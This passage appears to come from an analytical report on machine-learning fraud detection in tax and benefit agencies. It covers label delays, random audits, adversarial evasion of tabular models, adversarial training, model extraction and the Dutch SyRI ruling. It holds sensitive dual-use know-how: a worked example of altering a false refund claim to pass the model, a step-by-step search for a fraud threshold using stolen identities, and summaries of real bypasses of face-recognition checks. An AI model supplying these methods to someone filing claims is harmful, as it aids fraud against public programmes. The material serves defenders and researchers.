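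Some labels become more accurate over time. A claimant may win an appeal against a finding of fraud, or an employer's wage report may show that a refund already paid was based on invented earnings. An agency can keep recent cases out of training until such evidence arrives, but the model then learns about new kinds of fraud later. False labels that nobody discovers also stay in the training data, however long the agency waits.

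The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, found that the delays can be long. Its report *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) covers a model that suggests which items on an individual tax return an examiner should check. For 2021 returns, examinations began in October 2022 at the earliest and the model last ran in February 2023, so only examinations that opened and closed within those months could have informed it. In the division for large businesses, examinations that closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average.

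Labels that arrive early can also be misleading. IRS managers told TIGTA that examinations resulting in no change to the tax owed tend to close sooner than others. An agency that trains a model on the examinations closed so far will therefore have too many "legitimate" labels, even among its examined cases.

### Feeding examination results back into IRS models

The IRS models in TIGTA's report avoid the retraining loop described above because they do not learn from examination results. The model for individual returns uses no fraud labels. It calculates an expected amount for each line from the other lines, and gives the line a higher risk score the further the taxpayer's figure is from that amount. Undetected fraud could still affect the model because it trains on nearly all returns, so a false deduction that enough people claimed would start to look normal.

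This approach left the IRS unable to readily show whether its models selected returns better than the methods they replaced. TIGTA recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and refine the models, combine several algorithms where appropriate, and set up a plan for measuring performance. The IRS agreed with all three recommendations. It said it had already combined algorithms where appropriate, and that the other two would depend on staffing and new Treasury guidance.

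Using examination results would introduce selective labels. For example, TIGTA suggests that the model stop recommending an issue that consistently produces no adjustment. Examiners will then probably check that issue less often, and the IRS will have less evidence if fraudsters start to exploit it. TIGTA also suggests learning from productive issues that examiners added on their own initiative, which is safer because the model did not choose those issues.

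### Correcting for selection

Statisticians can try to correct for the way an agency chose its cases. One method is to weight the examined cases. If officials examined one in ten claims of a certain kind, each examined claim counts ten times in training. Another method is to fit a model to the cases with known outcomes and use its predictions as substitute labels for the rest, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls "reject inference by extrapolation".

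Both methods assume that, among claims with the same recorded features, the examined ones are no more likely to be fraudulent than the others. This assumption fails if a caseworker picked a claim because the claimant sounded evasive on the telephone and nobody recorded the call. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that analysts cannot adjust for information they do not have. Weighting also requires every kind of claim to have some chance of being examined, but low-scoring claims have no chance under a strict threshold.

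Corrections may still help an agency choose among the kinds of cases it already examines. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues developed a method for Italian sole proprietors' tax returns that accounts for people having chosen the past audits. They conclude that better selection could raise substantially more revenue, without any randomised audits. But an agency has to examine some claims below its threshold to know how much fraud they contain.

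### Random audits and what they cost

In a random audit, the agency fully examines a case chosen by chance, whatever its score. The legal scholar Lawsky objects that such audits burden compliant taxpayers and fail to target known areas of non-compliance, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022).

The invented agency's figures support this objection. If it audits 5,000 of its 9.8 million unflagged claims, it should find about 20 frauds and put about 4,980 people who did nothing wrong through an examination. The same number of reviews in the ordinary queue would find about 1,500 frauds at the model's average precision of 30%. The agency would miss fewer of those frauds if it gave up only the lowest-scoring cases in the queue, but it would still miss far more than 20.

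However, the model can already find the 1,500 frauds. The 20 found by random audit let the agency estimate how many frauds the model misses, which it cannot do from its review queue. Each audited claim represents 1,960 unflagged claims, so 20 frauds imply roughly 39,000 missed ones. The audits also supply correct labels for frauds that the agency would otherwise have recorded as legitimate claims, and the agency can weight the audited claims because it knows their chance of selection. The case for random audits is therefore strong as long as their number stays small.

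### How many audits are enough

The number of frauds in a random sample varies by chance. If a share p of the unflagged claims is fraudulent and the agency audits n of them, it should find np frauds on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). With 5,000 audits and a fraud share of 0.41%, the average is about 20 and the standard deviation about 4.5. About 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations of the average.

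| Missed frauds among 9.8 million claims | Average found in 5,000 audits | Range for about 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 20 | 12 to 29 |
| 50,000 | 26 | 16 to 35 |
| 80,000 | 41 | 28 to 53 |

If missed fraud doubles, the agency will usually notice, because the ranges for 40,000 and 80,000 barely overlap, but it could easily overlook a 25% increase. An agency that finds 20 frauds can conclude only that it probably missed between about 24,000 and 61,000. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many audits, or 20,000.

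A sample of this size is nearly useless for small groups of claims. In the example with newly registered employers, 875 claims were unflagged after two retrainings, 350 of them fraudulent. A random sample of 5,000 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of the 875. Stratified sampling can improve the agency's chances, but only if somebody already suspects the right group. The agency divides claims into groups, audits a larger share of the suspect groups, and weights the results to restore the true proportions.

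### The National Research Program

The IRS has run a stratified random audit programme, the National Research Program, since tax year 2001. It uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and to update the models that select ordinary audits. One of these models is the Discriminant Index Function, a 1969 scoring formula that TIGTA says depends on the programme's data.

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) used data for 2014 and 2015 from the programme of random tax audits to estimate that about 65% of taxpayers with income from their own unincorporated business had under-reported it. That figure includes honest mistakes, so an agency cannot use it to estimate how many deliberate frauds to expect. With under-reporting this common, a few thousand random audits can produce many useful labels for common errors, but rare frauds such as invented employers may hardly appear.

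The programme's sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, according to GAO. The IRS now uses machine-learning models to help choose the returns. For 2021, it picked 1,500 at random from groups that the models helped to define, and every return had some chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in tax. Auditing those 2,500 may recover more money, but it provides poor evidence of what the models miss.

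The reduction particularly affects the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit-like payment to low-paid workers. The programme used to audit more than 2,500 returns claiming the credit each year and now audits fewer than 500. The IRS is considering adding data from ordinary audits to make up for small samples, which would bring back the selection problem that random audits avoid. Ordinary audits are also declining, with 30% fewer new audits of individual returns in fiscal year 2025 than a year earlier, according to TIGTA figures reported by CFO Brew.

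Even a random audit can produce a false label, because examiners miss things. To allow for this, the IRS estimates what its best examiners would have found in every case. GAO reports that the adjustment raised estimated under-reporting of individual income tax for 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and that IRS officials do not know whether the result is too high or too low. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the programme's usual examiners generally identified different potential problems. If all the usual examiners overlook a scheme, the adjustment does not correct for it, and the IRS records the returns of taxpayers who used it as compliant.

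## Altering a claim so that the model passes it

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the claim until it resembles the legitimate cases the model learned from.

### A formal definition

Evasion is an optimisation problem for the person filing the claim:

minimise c(x, x′) over x′, subject to s(x′) ≤ t, x′ ∈ V(x) and c(x, x′) < G(x)

The fraudulent claim as first drafted is x, and the altered version is x′. The model gives the altered claim the score s(x′), and t is the threshold. V(x) is the set of altered claims that this attacker could file and that the agency's systems would accept. The cost, c, covers the attacker's effort, expenses and any part of the payment they give up. G(x) is what the original claim would have earned if the agency had paid it.

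The last condition keeps the fraud profitable. Someone who reduces a false $3,000 claim to zero will avoid review but gain nothing. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition but replaces this condition with a fixed limit on the cost.

### Why methods built for images fail on tables

Much of the research on evasion concerns image recognition. A typical attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that does. Pixel values lie on a continuous scale, so almost any small change still gives a valid picture, and a person sees no difference.

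Tax and benefit records are harder to manipulate. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and describes the obstacles. A claimant cannot change some fields, such as a date of birth that the agency already holds. Other fields accept only whole numbers or a fixed list of categories, so a claimant cannot enter a value between "employed" and "unemployed". Fields can also be linked by arithmetic, such as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. Simple automated checks will catch many records that break these rules.

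Even a valid change can fail as an attack if it also changes which decision is correct. Switching a loan applicant from employed to unemployed alters a single field, but it makes the applicant a worse risk, so a rejection would be correct.

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues tested five image-type attacks on eleven tabular datasets. In their opening example, from a German credit dataset, the attack raises the loan from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, extends it from 24 to 31.3 months and lowers the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. The loan nearly doubles and the applicant becomes five years younger, yet the researchers call these changes minor and realistic. The attack also changes the prediction from repayment to default, which no applicant would want. A high success rate for this kind of attack shows that a model is sensitive to its inputs, but it is poor evidence of what a claimant could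 achieve.

Decision trees create a further difficulty because image attacks follow the slope of the model's error, and a tree has no slope between its cut-offs.

### A worked example

Suppose an employer reports that it paid a worker $30,000 and withheld $6,000 in tax. The tax rate is 20% of wages after work expenses. The worker had no expenses, so she is owed nothing. She controls two fields on the form, her stated wages and her expenses, and the refund follows from them by arithmetic:

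refund = 6,000 − 0.2 × (stated wages − expenses)

The agency's model starts each claim at log-odds of −4.6, or a 1% probability of fraud. It adds 2.5 if stated wages differ from the employer's figure by more than $1,000, 2.0 if the refund exceeds $2,500, and 1.5 if expenses exceed a quarter of stated wages. The agency reviews claims that score above 0.10.

| Version of the claim | Stated wages | Expenses | Employer's figure | Refund | Score |
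|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | $24,000 | $9,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 | 0.80 |
| Image-style alteration | $24,000 | $9,000 | $24,000 | $2,499 | 0.04 |
| Lower expenses only | $24,000 | $6,500 | $30,000 | $2,500 | 0.35 |
| True wages, higher expenses | $30,000 | $12,500 | $30,000 | $2,500 | 0.04 |

The model passes the claim with the image-style alteration, but the worker could not file it, because she cannot edit her employer's report and a refund of $2,499 does not match the other figures on the form. If she lowers her expenses instead, the claim is valid but still goes to review, because the wages she reports differ from her employer's figure.

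The last version works. She reports her wages truthfully, tells a bigger lie about her expenses, and gives up only $500 of the $3,000. This is the least costly evasion because no valid claim that passes this model pays more than $2,500.

This version also changes more fields than the image-style alteration. Numerical distance is therefore a poor measure of how hard a change is for her, since typing a different number on a form takes no extra effort. The real drawbacks for her are the lost $500 and the risk that somebody asks for receipts.

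### Attacks that respect the rules

Newer attacks build the validity rules into the search. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy distinguish four kinds of rule: which fields the attacker can change, each field's minimum and maximum values, each field's data type, and the relationships between fields. The attack turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record gets further from obeying it.

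One rule from their credit-scoring data requires a loan to run for 36 or 60 months and the number of open accounts not to exceed the total number of accounts. The penalty is

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A record with a 48-month term, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 12 + 2 = 14. The attack has to bring the penalty to zero while also increasing the model's error.

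Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack, CAPGD, does this in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the error minus the penalty. If a step takes the record too far from the original, CAPGD pulls it back. It then repairs exact equations by recalculating one side, as tax software would recalculate a refund. An earlier attack, CPGD, worked in much the same way but often got stuck among invalid records. CAPGD halves its step size when progress stalls, keeps some momentum from the previous step, and makes a second attempt from a random starting point nearby.

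Search-based attacks do not need a slope. Simonetto and colleagues used one called MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that keeps a collection of altered records, repeatedly varies and combines them, and retains the most promising. It is slower than CAPGD but also works on conventional models such as decision trees. The team's combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails.

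They tested the attacks on five kinds of neural network and four datasets. The table gives results for the credit-scoring data from Lending Club, a US loan company. Each figure is the percentage of loans belonging in the "rejected" class that the network still classified correctly.

| Neural network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
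| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The older CPGD attack had no measurable effect on any of the five networks, so a defender who tested only with it would have thought they were all safe. The large differences between the networks also suggest that the choice of model matters.

More rules make evasion harder but do not reliably prevent it. One of the other datasets, which records computer network traffic, has 360 rules linking its fields. On this dataset, CAPGD failed against all five neural networks, but MOEVA evaded TabNet every time and reduced VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8%. With ten times as many rounds of search, MOEVA also evaded VIME and RLN every time, while the other two models resisted it.

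### Learning the rules from data

In those experiments, people had to write the rules in advance. CaFA finds many of them automatically, using database methods for spotting errors in records. It looks for denial constraints, which are rules that forbid certain combinations of conditions. In a tax database, for example, two records should not have the same employer number and different employer names. CaFA accepts a rule even if a few records break it, because real data contain mistakes.

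The system then alters a record with its own gradient method, changing few fields and keeping the largest change small. Finally, a logic solver adjusts the result until it satisfies the mined rules, while trying to preserve the misclassification.

Ben-Tov and colleagues dispute earlier researchers' conclusion that validity rules make models harder to fool. Under the same type of rules that the earlier work used, their gradient method succeeded in up to 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60.0% before. The older success rates were lower partly because the attacks were weak.

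An agency could also use mined rules, and it has far more records to learn them from than any outsider. The rules would help it reject impossible claims before scoring, but they would not stop the last claim in the worked example, which is false without breaking any rule.

In these experiments, CAPGD and CaFA require access to the model's inner workings, and MOEVA requires its scores. A taxpayer sees neither and would have to estimate the threshold by seeing which claims the agency pays. The results therefore describe the worst case, an attacker such as an insider or a supplier's engineer who has a copy of the model. They also come mainly from neural networks, whereas agencies commonly use boosted trees.

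### A claim of 99% success

*An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) reports an attack that fooled two insurance-fraud models 99% of the time without access to the training data or the models' inner workings. The set-up gives little reason to think that the result applies to claims that people could file.

The study used 1,000 public records with 38 features. Despite the title, the data appear to concern car insurance, because the features that mattered most to the models included incident severity and the value of a vehicle claim. The attack trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into artificial records. A substitute model classifies each record, and training adjusts the generator until the substitute assigns the classification the attacker wants.

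Pang and Li's abstract describes subtle modifications of real claims, but their method starts from random noise. They describe no check that the values are possible or that the fields are consistent with one another. The generated records also don't correspond to actual frauds, in which a claimant wants to be paid for something. The attack meets only the condition about the score in the formal definition.

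Other details weaken the result. The generator's last layer produces 12 numbers, and Pang and Li do not explain how these correspond to 38 features. One of the two models was poor at finding fraud even before the attack, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.42. Repeatedly adding random noise to records cut the accuracy of the other, XGBoost, from 81% to 7%. If noise alone does that much damage, the 99% probably reflects how easily strange inputs cause errors in these small models, rather than how well the attack disguises fraud. Ordinary checks on incoming claims should remove most such inputs.

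### False statements and real changes in behaviour

People can alter a record by lying or by changing what they do. If a claimant invents $12,500 of expenses, an official can expose the lie by asking for receipts. A claimant who works fewer hours to stay under an income limit has a true record, so an investigator has no false statement to find, and she may have done nothing illegal. Both kinds of change can make a model less accurate.

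People have made false statements to benefit programmes in response to known rules. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, summarise two examples. After a census asked about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula used to decide who was eligible for a social programme, and manipulation followed on a scale equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

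Björkegren and colleagues studied real changes in behaviour in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. This meant they could not report false figures and had to make more calls if they wanted to look like frequent callers.

In some weeks the app paid people for one behaviour, such as sending texts in the evening, at rates that the researchers varied at random. This showed how hard each behaviour was to change. In other weeks it offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if a model classified them from their phone use as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only that offer. Others also saw the exact formula, in plain language, and could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn them.

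The researchers' model of the response is simple. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour and changing it costs ½c(x − x₀)², where x₀ is what the person would do anyway, the best choice is

x = x₀ + β/c

A low c therefore means a large response. In the experiment, c was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). Taken at face value, these figures imply that a payment of one US cent per unit would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only 2 extra calls.

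The team used these costs to train a "strategy-robust" rule, which accounts for the response and relies less on behaviours that are easy to change. Disclosing the formula made the standard rule's predictions 23% worse, but the robust rule's only about 8% worse. A revised manuscript, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, reports 9.3% for the robust rule, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

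The robust rule appears to be almost as accurate as the standard one when the formula stays secret. For the rule that predicted income, the typical payment error estimated in the appendix is $3.57 under the standard version and $3.58 under the robust one. When the formula is disclosed, the estimates are $3.88 and $3.59. These results would interest an agency that has to explain its decisions or suspects that fraudsters already understand its model.

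Organised tax fraud differs from this setting, where participants risked no penalty, the sums were small, and each rule was a simple weighted sum of a few features. An agency also cannot pay people to commit fraud to measure how hard each feature is to fake, but it could ask investigators for estimates or use past cases. The appendix tested a similar, cheaper approach, asking people hypothetical questions about changing their behaviour. For the income rule, this achieved most of the improvement, with an estimated error of $3.64 under disclosure.

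### Relying on information from other people

The worker in the example succeeded because nobody else had reported her expenses. Suppose employers also had to confirm work expenses, and the model added 2.5 to the log-odds when the claimed and confirmed amounts differed by more than $1,000. Her $12,500 claim would score 0.35 and go to review. To pass, she would have to stay within $1,000 of her employer's figures for both wages and expenses. Her largest possible refund would then fall from $2,500 to $400.

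Independently reported features are therefore a strong defence against individual claimants, and the agency does not have to predict what an attack will look like. But they are only as reliable as the people who supply them. In the Kenya experiment, the difficulty of manipulation was 1.11 for receiving a call and 0.48 for making one, so involving another person roughly doubled the difficulty, but a friend can still agree to ring. The equivalent in tax is a front company that reports false wages to match its supposed employees' claims.

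Björkegren and colleagues criticise the common practice of dividing features into those that people can manipulate and those they cannot, because people can change most behaviours with some effort or expense. An agency that trusts employers' reports completely gives criminals a reason to set up employers of their own. It also harms honest workers when an employer reports late or makes a mistake, because a worker's correct claim will not match the employer's report and she cannot fix the mismatch.

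### Getting past identity checks

Independent records can even help a thief who files under a stolen identity, because the employer's report and past returns belong to a real person with an ordinary history. Agencies therefore check who is filing before they score the claim. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists two cases in which people got past such checks to reach public money.

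In the Chinese case, two people deceived the facial recognition that protected a local government's tax system, starting in 2018. They bought photographs of other people, turned them into videos and supplied these to the system in place of live video from a phone's camera. They then issued false invoices through a shell company. The catalogue lists the proceeds as $77 million, but that may be the face value of the invoices, which would be much more than the tax lost.

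The other case involves ID.me, the face recognition service in NIST's example. According to the catalogue, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs. He then wore the matching wig in the selfie that ID.me compared with each licence.

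Neither scheme needed the mathematical methods described above. In California the face comparison correctly matched the man in the selfie to the man on the licence; the mistake was accepting a forged licence. A more accurate face-matching model would not have stopped him. Features that connect claims might have, because many identities sharing a few bank accounts or addresses look suspicious even when each claimant's history is clean.

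### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion by including altered cases in its training data. In place of the settings that best fit the recorded cases, the developers look for the settings that best fit the worst versions of those cases that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of Σ max over x′ ∈ V(x) of L(θ, x′, y)

As in the formula for poisoning, θ is the model's settings and L measures how badly the model fits, here for a single case with the label y. In each round, the training program alters the known frauds within the rules to lower their scores, then trains the model on the altered versions, still labelled "fraudulent". The next round attacks the improved model, so the alterations have to become more effective. The countermeasure in the Milan bank study was similar but simpler, with one round of artificial frauds.

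Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, adapted the method to features that attackers influence only indirectly. Someone who changes the amount of a card payment also changes the account's average spending and every other feature computed from that payment. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) therefore alter the raw payment and recalculate the features before each training step, so that the features of an artificial fraud are consistent with one another, as they would be in a real one.

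On real card-fraud data, their method prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks, and they describe it as essential under very aggressive ones. When there was no attack, using the method lowered performance by less than 7%. If a 7% loss fell entirely on recall, the invented agency from earlier sections would catch 55,800 frauds a season instead of 60,000. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much evasion the agency faces, which it may not know. The method suits refund claims in principle, since they also have features that depend on one another.

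Adversarial training can make some models much worse. Simonetto and colleagues applied it to the five networks in the credit-scoring test. It raised TabTransformer's accuracy under the combined attack from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from zero to 63.0%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered loans. VIME improved only to 10.4%. STG's accuracy on unaltered loans fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet no longer identified any of the loans that belonged in the rejected class. An agency would have to test the retrained model on ordinary cases as well as attacked ones before using it.

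If V(x) lets the training program alter frauds more freely than real fraudsters can, the program produces artificial frauds that look like honest claims, and the model learns to flag honest people. If V(x) is too narrow, training prepares the model only for weak attacks. In the worked example, the worker's final claim is identical on every feature to that of a colleague who really spent $12,500 on work expenses, so training cannot give the two claims different scores. To tell them apart, the agency needs more information, such as a receipt or a report from the employer.

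## Probing and copying a model through its decisions

People outside an agency cannot see its fraud-detection model, but they can file claims and note what happens to each one. With enough claims and outcomes, they can attempt model extraction by training a copy to predict the agency's decisions.

### What each outcome reveals

| What the claimant sees | What it suggests | Other possible explanations |
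|---|---|---|
| Prompt payment | The score did not exceed the threshold | An official reviewed and cleared the claim quickly |
| Payment after a delay | The model flagged the claim and an official cleared it | A backlog, or a late report from an employer |
| A request for documents | The model flagged the claim, perhaps because of the item in question | A random audit, or an official's own choice of what to check |
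| A refusal with reasons | An official found a false or unsupported entry | The model may have flagged the claim for a different reason |

To train a copy, a group would use the fields of each claim as features and label the claim 0 if the agency paid promptly and 1 if it did not. Any ordinary training program can learn from this data. The copy would lack the features that outsiders cannot see, such as an employer's report or the number of other claims that name the same bank account, so it would misclassify claims for which these features matter.

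### Finding one threshold

In the previous section's example, workers earned $30,000 and had $6,000 of tax withheld. The model passed a claim with truthful wages if the refund was $2,500 or less. Suppose a group has stolen the identities of several such workers and wants to find this limit, which could be between $0 and $6,000. The group first claims a $3,000 refund, and each claim halves the remaining range.

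| Claim | Refund claimed | Outcome | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | Review | $0 to $3,000 |
| 2 | $1,500 | Payment | $1,500 to $3,000 |
| 3 | $2,250 | Payment | $2,250 to $3,000 |
| 4 | $2,625 | Review | $2,250 to $2,625 |
| 5 | $2,438 | Payment | $2,438 to $2,625 |
| 6 | $2,531 | Review | $2,438 to $2,531 |
| 7 | $2,484 | Payment | $2,484 to $2,531 |

After n clean answers, the range is 1/2ⁿ of its original width. Narrowing it to a hundredth requires 2ⁿ to be at least 100, so n must be at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6. Seven answers are therefore enough, and here they leave a range of about $47. The four successful claims also pay the group about $8,700, although it would probably lose three identities to the three reviews.

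### Why a real model takes more claims

If each outcome takes three weeks, this search takes 21 weeks with seven claims filed one after another. The group can save time by filing several claims at once, but then it needs more identities. Nine evenly spaced claims divide the range into ten parts, and nine more divide the correct part into ten again.

| Rounds | Claims per round | Total claims | Weeks |
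|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 3 |

Copying a model takes many more claims when its features interact. If the seven claims had also misstated the workers' wages, the mismatch with the employer's figure alone would have pushed every score to 0.11 or more, above the threshold of 0.10. The agency would have reviewed all seven, and the group would have learned nothing about the $2,500 limit. A model with ten yes-or-no features that each shift the refund limit could have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different limits. Finding all of them at seven claims each would take 7,168 claims. But a fraudster needs only one combination that passes, so the difficulty of copying the whole model should not reassure an agency much.

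Chance can also make the answers unreliable. Suppose the agency reviews a random 20% of claims below the limit and skips a random 20% of those above it. The probability that all seven answers are correct is then 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The group could raise its chance of success to about 87% by filing nine claims at each step and following the majority, but it would need 63 claims. An ordinary programme of random audits has almost no such effect, because the 5,000 audits considered earlier for the invented agency would touch only about one in 2,000 unflagged claims.

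### Experiments on copying tabular models

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copied five kinds of model on six public datasets, using at most 1,000 queries per model, or 100 for the smallest dataset. The attack starts from a few examples of each class and generates varied new cases. It then takes pairs of cases that the model classifies differently and searches between them in eight steps, much like the search for the refund limit.

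The researchers measured fidelity, the share of new cases on which the copy and the original agree. On data about which crops suit different soils and climates, fidelity was about 90% for a decision tree and 91% for a random forest. On handwritten digits, it was only 50% and 73%.

A tax agency reveals much less than the models in this study did. Each query immediately returned the model's probability for every class, and the attacker knew what type of model to train and had data from the same source. The study included no fraud data and no gradient-boosted trees.

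An attacker may not need real samples to copy a model. Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021) generated their queries from public statistics, such as means and variances, and report in *First to Possess His Statistics* that this worked as well as earlier attacks that needed real samples. Tax agencies routinely publish statistics on incomes and deductions, though an attacker would still have to file the resulting claims.

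When fraud is rare, fidelity is misleading in the same way as accuracy. A copy that predicted payment for every claim would agree with the invented agency's model 98% of the time. Submitting a thousand ordinary-looking claims would produce only about 20 flags to learn from. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) notes that imbalanced data can also shift a copy's dividing line away from the original's.

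### How much explanations add

Some services return an explanation with each decision. This may be a feature ranking, which lists the items that most influenced the result, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed it. A refusal letter that gives a counterfactual reveals far more about the model than one that gives a feature ranking.

Magara and colleagues tested feature rankings from two common explanation programs, SHAP and LIME, in an existing model-copying attack that uses them to decide which features to vary next. Choosing features at random produced copies that were about as good on average. Using the rankings lowered fidelity by an average of 0.16 percentage points with SHAP and 0.64 with LIME, and neither average differed clearly from zero.

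LIME also reveals the cut-offs it uses to divide each numerical feature into ranges. These improved fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points. However, by default the cut-offs are quartiles of the background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. In the 12 cases where LIME's cut-offs clearly helped, the attacker's own worked about as well. The attacker's cut-offs were less effective only when the attacker's data lacked most of the classes. A letter that names the most important item on a claim would probably do little to help an attacker copy the model, though the experiment tested only one way of using the rankings.

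With a counterfactual such as "we would have paid a refund of $2,500 without review", the group could learn from one letter what took it seven claims to find out. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used such answers to build faithful copies of models with few queries. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) developed methods that provably produce perfect copies of tree-based models, including gradient-boosted ones.

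Magara and colleagues object that exact reconstruction of this kind requires the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses, which real services rarely provide. An agency would also explain only its refusals. According to *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), an attacker can still rebuild a model from explanations of refusals alone, but this is harder in theory.

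### Probing of unemployment systems during the pandemic

Criminals tested US unemployment systems on a large scale in 2020 and 2021. The news organisation ProPublica reviewed messages on more than 25 chat forums, some with thousands of participants, where people sold stolen identities and instructions for filing false claims in particular states. Members told each other which states were still paying. When a guide stopped working, sellers soon offered a new one.

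Some of the advice was about automated detection. One guide for New York warned users to type their entries because a script checked for copying and pasting. Other guides advised against switching devices or internet addresses halfway through an application. According to a person familiar with the episode, a bot also repeatedly completed New York's application process. Elsewhere, fraudsters hired low-paid workers abroad to enter the data by hand, according to the security company F5.

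The sellers had a reason to exaggerate, and Michigan's unemployment agency called their messages false advertising. The guides were mostly about identity checks, application forms and anti-bot software, and ProPublica did not report that anyone had trained a copy of a state's fraud model. But the forums pooled the outcomes of many strangers' claims, and a group would collect data for a copy in the same way.

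The networks described to Miller, of the Program Integrity Alliance, also moved to call centres when their scripted online applications failed. She predicts that autonomous AI agents will file thousands of applications at once, answer verification emails, speak to call-centre staff and learn from each failure. She argues that the technology already exists, but describes no case in which criminals have used it against an agency. Such agents would make it easier to file 99 claims at once instead of seven in succession, but the agency would not answer any sooner, and each claim would still need a plausible identity and somewhere to receive the money.

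### The dispute over secrecy

Miller considers refusal letters a particular weakness of government systems. The law requires agencies to give reasons, and she argues that each detailed letter gives fraudsters a data point for copying the model. She recommends that agencies review how much their letters reveal about what triggered a flag, while still meeting due-process requirements. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) reports that the IRS already keeps its selection criteria secret so that non-compliant filers cannot use them as a guide. German tax law also protects the details of such systems.

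The Dutch government used the same argument to defend SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system that linked government records to detect benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of personal data. Its risk model gave points for each suspicious indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and a total above a cut-off produced a potential match. The government withheld the indicators even from the judges, arguing that citizens could adjust their conduct if they knew them.

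In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify action and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. But without access to the model, it could not verify how the system selected people or whether the selection discriminated against them. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, because nobody outside the government could check how the model reached a result. The law also did not require anyone to tell them about the report. The court also counted the volume of data and the lack of independent review before each project against the legislation.

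The government had some technical grounds for its concern, because a points system with a fixed cut-off is relatively easy to probe. That does not explain why it refused to show the model to a court. Human Rights Watch (2020) stressed that the judges were not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. The court did not require publication, but it objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

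Some theorists also doubt that secrecy works. They study strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a favourable decision. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the problem in its modern form, wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution" because outsiders can often learn about a model from its outcomes (quoted in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, 2021). *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) shows that hiding a model can even increase its mistakes when people respond to earlier versions, as students do when they rely on last year's admission cut-off.

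These are mathematical results about settings where everyone may adapt, including people who deserve a favourable decision. They do not show that publishing a fraud model would reduce fraud.

Miller's argument is strongest for systems that refuse claims automatically and cite the model's own tests as the reason. It is weaker where an official decides, because the refusal letter then describes the official's findings. Fraudsters on the forums learned a great deal just from seeing which claims the states paid, and an agency cannot hide a payment from the person it pays. Fraudsters could still learn this way if letters were vaguer, and honest claimants would find it harder to appeal.

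### Giving reasons without the threshold

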